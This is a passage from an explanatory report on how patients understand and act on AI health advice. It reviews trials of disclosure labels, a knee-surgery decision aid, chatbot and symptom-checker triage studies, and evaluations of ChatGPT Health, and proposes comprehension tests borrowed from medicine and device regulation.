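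The Texas, California and EU notices must disclose that AI was involved, but they don't have to include an error rate, and nobody has to check that the patient understood.

### Trust after disclosure

Experiments on disclosure have mostly measured trust or satisfaction. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 100 online participants to rate written answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from GPT-3, a very old LLM. Physicians had already graded the AI's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants saw a randomly chosen label attributing the answers to a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI.

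Participants trusted the AI's accurate answers more when the label credited them to a doctor, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in its less accurate answers. If this holds more widely, labeling AI advice as AI makes people trust good advice somewhat less and does little to protect them from bad advice. But with about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect on the less accurate answers.

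*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,400 members of the Duke University health system's patient advisory panel. Respondents slightly preferred replies that AI had drafted, but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had drafted them.

Neither study tested whether people understood what the AI had done or when it might be wrong. A small fall in satisfaction seems a poor reason to keep patients uninformed, especially since patients who find out they were misled may lose much more trust. But just telling patients that AI was used probably does little to help them understand it. It gives them a reason to be wary of everything, the same problem that general warnings cause for clinicians.

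### A decision aid for knee replacement

Patients get more use from AI output when they have a real choice to make. People with advanced knee arthritis can have the joint replaced or manage with exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. The right choice depends partly on how much pain they can live with and how much risk they accept.

Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested a decision aid for this choice on 129 patients at a clinic in Texas. Everyone received digital education about arthritis and its treatments. The intervention group also rated their preferences, such as how willing they were to accept surgical risk, and received a personal report. The report estimated their chances of improving after surgery, of being no better or worse, and of having complications. The surgeon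 then went through the figures with them.

The main outcome was a score for the decision process, based on whether patients reported that the clinician had offered them a choice, discussed the pros and cons of each option and asked what they wanted. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger trial of the same aid.

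| Full aid compared with education alone | 2021 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 and 60 | 101 and 100 |
| Decision process score out of 100 | 69 and 49 | 84 and 71 |
| Knee score out of 100 at last follow-up | 51 and 43 | 70 and 47 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% and 12% | 25% and 15% |
| Knowledge of the options | Not compared | Not compared |

In the 2025 trial, patients who used the full aid also regretted their decision less after six to nine months, and 91% got the treatment they had wanted, compared with 76% of the comparison group. Their consultations were about two minutes longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

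The aid seems to have produced better conversations, but the trials don't show that patients understood the AI's estimates. The researchers left out the knowledge questions, partly because both groups had received the same education. The aid was also likely to raise the decision process score almost by design, since it made patients state their preferences and gave the surgeon a report to discuss. Patients and surgeons knew who had the aid, and the trials could not separate the effect of the AI's estimates from that of the preference questions.

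The aid is unlikely to explain the knee scores in the second trial. A gap of 22 points opened between three months and the last follow-up. Ten extra operations can't explain it, because the researchers found that patients in the intervention group did about equally well with or without surgery. Patients scored their own knees and knew which group they were in, which may account for part of the gap.

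Neither trial found a significant difference in surgery rates, but together they recorded 41 operations among 170 patients with the full aid and 22 among 160 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. More surgery could be a good result if those patients wanted it and had been missing out. However, the aid predicts the results of surgery but not of exercise or injections. A patient who reads that she has a 75% chance of improving after an operation can't compare this with her chance of improving without one, and may not notice that the second number is missing.

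A clinic could check this in a minute by asking her how many of 100 people like her would improve after surgery, and how many would improve without it. The correct answer to the second question is that the report doesn't give that number.

### What the chatbot knew and what people took from it

A patient using an LLM at home has to decide what to type and then what to do with the answer. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025) studied both steps in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK, and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they would normally use at home.

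| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an LLM chose the right level of care no more often than the comparison group did, and the comparison group's odds of naming a condition were about 1.8 times higher.

Many people left out important symptoms in their first message, so the LLM had only part of the scenario. The LLMs still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of people's final answers included one, so at least half of the people who saw a relevant condition left it out. These omissions are understandable because the LLMs typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, only about a third of their suggestions were relevant, and people had no good way to tell which ones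 were.

Small differences in wording could also change the LLM's advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have known that describing it differently would have changed the advice.

All three LLMs are old now. Newer ones know more and probably ask more questions, which should reduce the first loss. It is less clear whether they reduce the second, which depends on how people read the answer.

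### Reading a finished answer

A German experiment in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 600 people one case each, written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then saw an answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and chose again. The researchers had already entered the symptoms, so participants didn't have to type anything into the tools.

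| Share choosing correctly | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases suitable for home care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT's answers made people more cautious without making them more accurate overall. Both systems may have helped people recognise emergencies, but judging from the percentages, only about 22 people in each group had one, so the changes could be due to chance. The clearest difference was in minor problems, where more people decided they could stay at home after using Ada and fewer did after using ChatGPT.

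(Kopka and colleagues also report how often people switched to correct advice, but those counts conflict with the rest of the results. They include 170 people in the Ada group who were first wrong and then saw correct advice, when only about 141 of the group's 301 members were wrong at first.)

Interviews with 24 other people, who typed in the symptoms themselves, help explain this. Some liked Ada's estimates of how many people with these symptoms have a given injury, such as "4 out of 100 people". One man was fairly sure a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. People who felt confused or overwhelmed tended to choose to see a doctor quickly.

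Ada was among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so the experiment doesn't show that symptom checkers in general are better than chatbots. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of such tests, found that individual symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90% of cases. LLMs ranged from about 58% to 76%, and lay people without help averaged 47% to 62%, depending on the study. Someone who had a good experience with one symptom checker could be badly misled by another, and app stores give little help in telling them apart.

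### Telling accurate advice from inaccurate

The most direct test of this is a second experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which 96 people judged answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

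When a lay person judged an answer valid, the odds that it was accurate rose by a factor of only about 1.1 (95 ÷ 87, using the earlier odds calculation for confidence signals), so the judgement was almost worthless as evidence. In a separate group, people guessed whether an answer came from a doctor or from AI and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

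The title's claim that people "over trust" AI goes a little too far. Physicians graded each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and three "maybe" grades out of four were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group. Some of those answers may therefore have been vague or incomplete rather than dangerous, and it is understandable that lay people found them acceptable. Participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. Someone with the illness might read more carefully, or might accept any reassuring answer.

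*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes another test of the same ability, in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT incomplete questions like those people type when trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts agreed on only 34% of the answers. This shows that lay people judge the answers differently from experts, but not that they trust the answers too much, because the review doesn't report which group judged them more favorably.

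### Tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers in New York published the first independent evaluation of its safety, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They wrote 60 scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race, whether the patient had insurance, and whether a friend played down the symptoms. Three physicians had agreed on how urgent each case was.

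The chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well, but recommended too little urgency in 52% of its responses to cases that the physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. It also displayed its suicide helpline banner less reliably when users described a specific plan than in some lower-risk cases. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), playing the symptoms down multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice by 11.7. Patients and their families often play symptoms down, so it is worth telling them about this weakness.

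*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that the 52% rate for emergencies came from only four scenarios. Four scenarios under 16 conditions make 64 responses, and the exact figure, 51.6%, corresponds to 33 of them.

That replication ran the same scenarios through six leading LLMs in several formats. On the four emergencies, the LLMs gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses in the original test's exact format, which made them pick a letter, and in 50% of responses when they could answer freely. Every free answer that counted as a failure recommended same-day care instead of emergency care. Across the free answers, 60% made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report.

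This doesn't show that the answers were safe. "Go to the emergency department if your breathing gets worse" is good advice only for someone who can tell that her breathing is getting worse, and a patient who has been getting slowly more breathless all day may have stopped noticing. Neither study included patients, so neither showed who would act on conditional advice like this. The replication tested other LLMs on the four emergencies, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health itself would fail in ordinary use.

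### Borrowing tests from medicines and watches

Companies that sell nonprescription medicines have long had to consider what happens when no professional is present. The FDA describes two kinds of study for them. One is the label-comprehension test, in which people read the label and answer questions about imaginary users, such as whether a man who takes blood thinners should take the medicine. The company decides beforehand which messages matter most and what share of people must understand each one. The FDA advises companies to include people who read poorly.

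In a self-selection test, each person uses the label to decide whether the product is right for them, and a clinician compares that decision with their medical history. People can understand the label and still fail this test, for example if they know that the medicine is unsafe with kidney disease but don't realise that their own condition counts as kidney disease.

Health devices add simulated use, the realistic testing described earlier. The FDA's rules for over-the-counter software that records a heart trace require human-factors tests to show that users can interpret the output and understand when to seek medical care. Many smartwatches also watch for an irregular pulse, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm. The three tests could be adapted from a watch to a chatbot like this:

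| Test | Smartwatch that detects an irregular pulse | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | A man has chest pain but no alert. Can he assume his heart is fine? | A chatbot has not asked how suddenly a headache began. Can its user trust the reassurance? |
| Self-selection | Does someone who already has atrial fibrillation realise that the alert isn't meant for her? | Does someone with signs of a stroke call an ambulance instead of opening the chatbot? |
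| Simulated use | Can she read the result and decide whether she needs a doctor? | Can she describe a problem in her own words and reach the right next step? |

The tests suit the watch better than a chatbot because the watch does one job, and its manufacturer can list who should not use the feature. A chatbot will answer almost any question from anyone, so no label can list all the wrong uses. Patients also have to decide whether to use a chatbot for each new problem, since it might be sensible for a woman to ask about a rash but dangerous for her to ask about chest pain the next day.

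A chatbot could do the most harm to people who have an emergency but wouldn't choose emergency care on their own, because they are the most likely to consult it instead of calling an ambulance. Before seeing any advice, about a third of the people with an emergency in Kopka's experiment did not choose emergency care. A warning on the first screen won't help such people if they don't recognise their symptoms in it, so the chatbot has to redirect them to emergency care during the conversation, and testers have to check that it does.

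Simulated use can work for a chatbot, and the Oxford study is a good model. But a chatbot's output varies, so one successful conversation proves little. By the calculation given earlier for device tests, ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 conversations without a failure for a single kind of emergency. When Bean and colleagues had other LLMs play the patients, which is much cheaper and might appeal to developers, the results did not predict those of real people.

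A developer could reasonably test about ten situations in which a wrong decision could kill someone, and repeat the tests after each major update. Most of what the chatbot does would remain untested, but readers would learn more from these tests than from a medical exam score. Testers should let people answer in their own words and then record what they decide to do, because the replication of the ChatGPT Health study shows how much a forced format can change the result.

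### Ways of helping patients

Several methods could help patients to use AI advice well, but researchers have tested few of them on understanding.

| Aid | Example | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language label | "This tool can't examine you. It only knows what you tell it." | Little testing on patients |
| Teach-back | The doctor asks the patient to explain the estimate in her own words | Apparently none |
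| Worked examples of errors | A short story in which a chatbot missed a clot because the user left out a long flight | Apparently none |
| Structured questions | The chatbot asks for medicines, timing and past illnesses before it answers | One randomised study by a developer |
| Prompts to seek care | "Call an ambulance now if your face droops or your speech is slurred" | Indirect |

The education in the knee trials was written for children of about 11 to 13, which is a sensible level for adults in pain. Because both groups received it, the trials can't show how much it helped. In ordinary care, clinicians have used teach-back for years, and patients usually remember more when they do. Clinicians could easily use it to explain an AI estimate too. A chatbot could do something similar by asking "What would make you call for help tonight?" before the conversation ends, and correcting any mistakes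 in the answer.

The evidence for structured questions comes from Google. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave 802 American adults either a chatbot that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment or an ordinary chatbot built on the same LLM. The structured chatbot gathered their medical background, explained what to expect and helped them write a ranked list of questions. Its conversations fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the ordinary chatbot. Structured questions could reduce the first problem in the Oxford study, where people left out details that mattered. Preparing for an appointment is also a safer use of a chatbot, since a doctor sees the patient soon afterwards. The researchers leave the question of whether the appointments went better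 to later studies.

Prompts to seek care are useful only if they are selective. A chatbot that ends every answer with "see a doctor" gives the same message to a person with a cold and a person with a heart attack, and both will learn to ignore it. ChatGPT's effect on minor problems in the German experiment suggests another drawback. If advice sends people to a doctor for problems they could treat themselves, it leaves fewer appointments for others. A good prompt states which symptom needs attention, what to do about it and how soon.

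Worked examples of errors seem the most promising of the untested methods, because they show people how their own actions caused the failure. A fair trial would give one group three short examples and another a general warning, let both use the same chatbot on new cases, and count right and wrong decisions separately. Trials of patients' AI tools rarely measure whether people understand them. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials, 22 of them of conversational or adaptive AI. It sorted outcomes into clinical and organisational ones, with no category for understanding of the system. Its criteria would have excluded a trial that measured only understanding, so a few may exist. Researchers have repeatedly planted errors in the advice they give to doctors, but no comparable trial seems to have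 followed patients making decisions about their own illness.

### Literacy, language and disability

People who find health information hardest to understand are often missing from these studies. The 600 Germans in the self-triage experiment were 31 years old on average, and more than half had a degree. Most of Shekar's participants were under 50. Both groups came from online panels, so they were used to reading instructions on a screen.

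The knee trials were more inclusive. About half of the patients in the second one were Hispanic or Latino, about half had no education beyond high school, and the aid was available in Spanish. But the researchers in the first trial did not measure health literacy. They acknowledge that some patients may not have been able to read or understand everything, and they suggest adding audio or video.

LLMs need separate tests in each language patients use. People describe pain, dizziness and breathlessness with idioms that don't translate directly, so an LLM that handles a case well in English may ask the wrong question in another language. The Mount Sinai team has not yet tested ChatGPT Health in languages other than English.

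A disability can prevent a patient from using even a well-designed signal. A blind patient can't use a red or green light unless the software also gives its meaning in text that a screen reader can read aloud. A deaf patient can't use a voice assistant, and someone with dementia may depend on a daughter who types the questions and leaves out what she hasn't noticed. In England, the NHS's Accessible Information Standard already requires services to give disabled patients information in a form they can understand, and hospitals could do the same with what they tell these patients about AI.

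Testers could reserve places for people who read poorly, as makers of medicines do, and for people who speak another language at home, use a screen reader or rely on a carer. They could also report each group's results separately, because a test of 300 people could have an overall pass rate of 90% even if all 30 poor readers in it failed.
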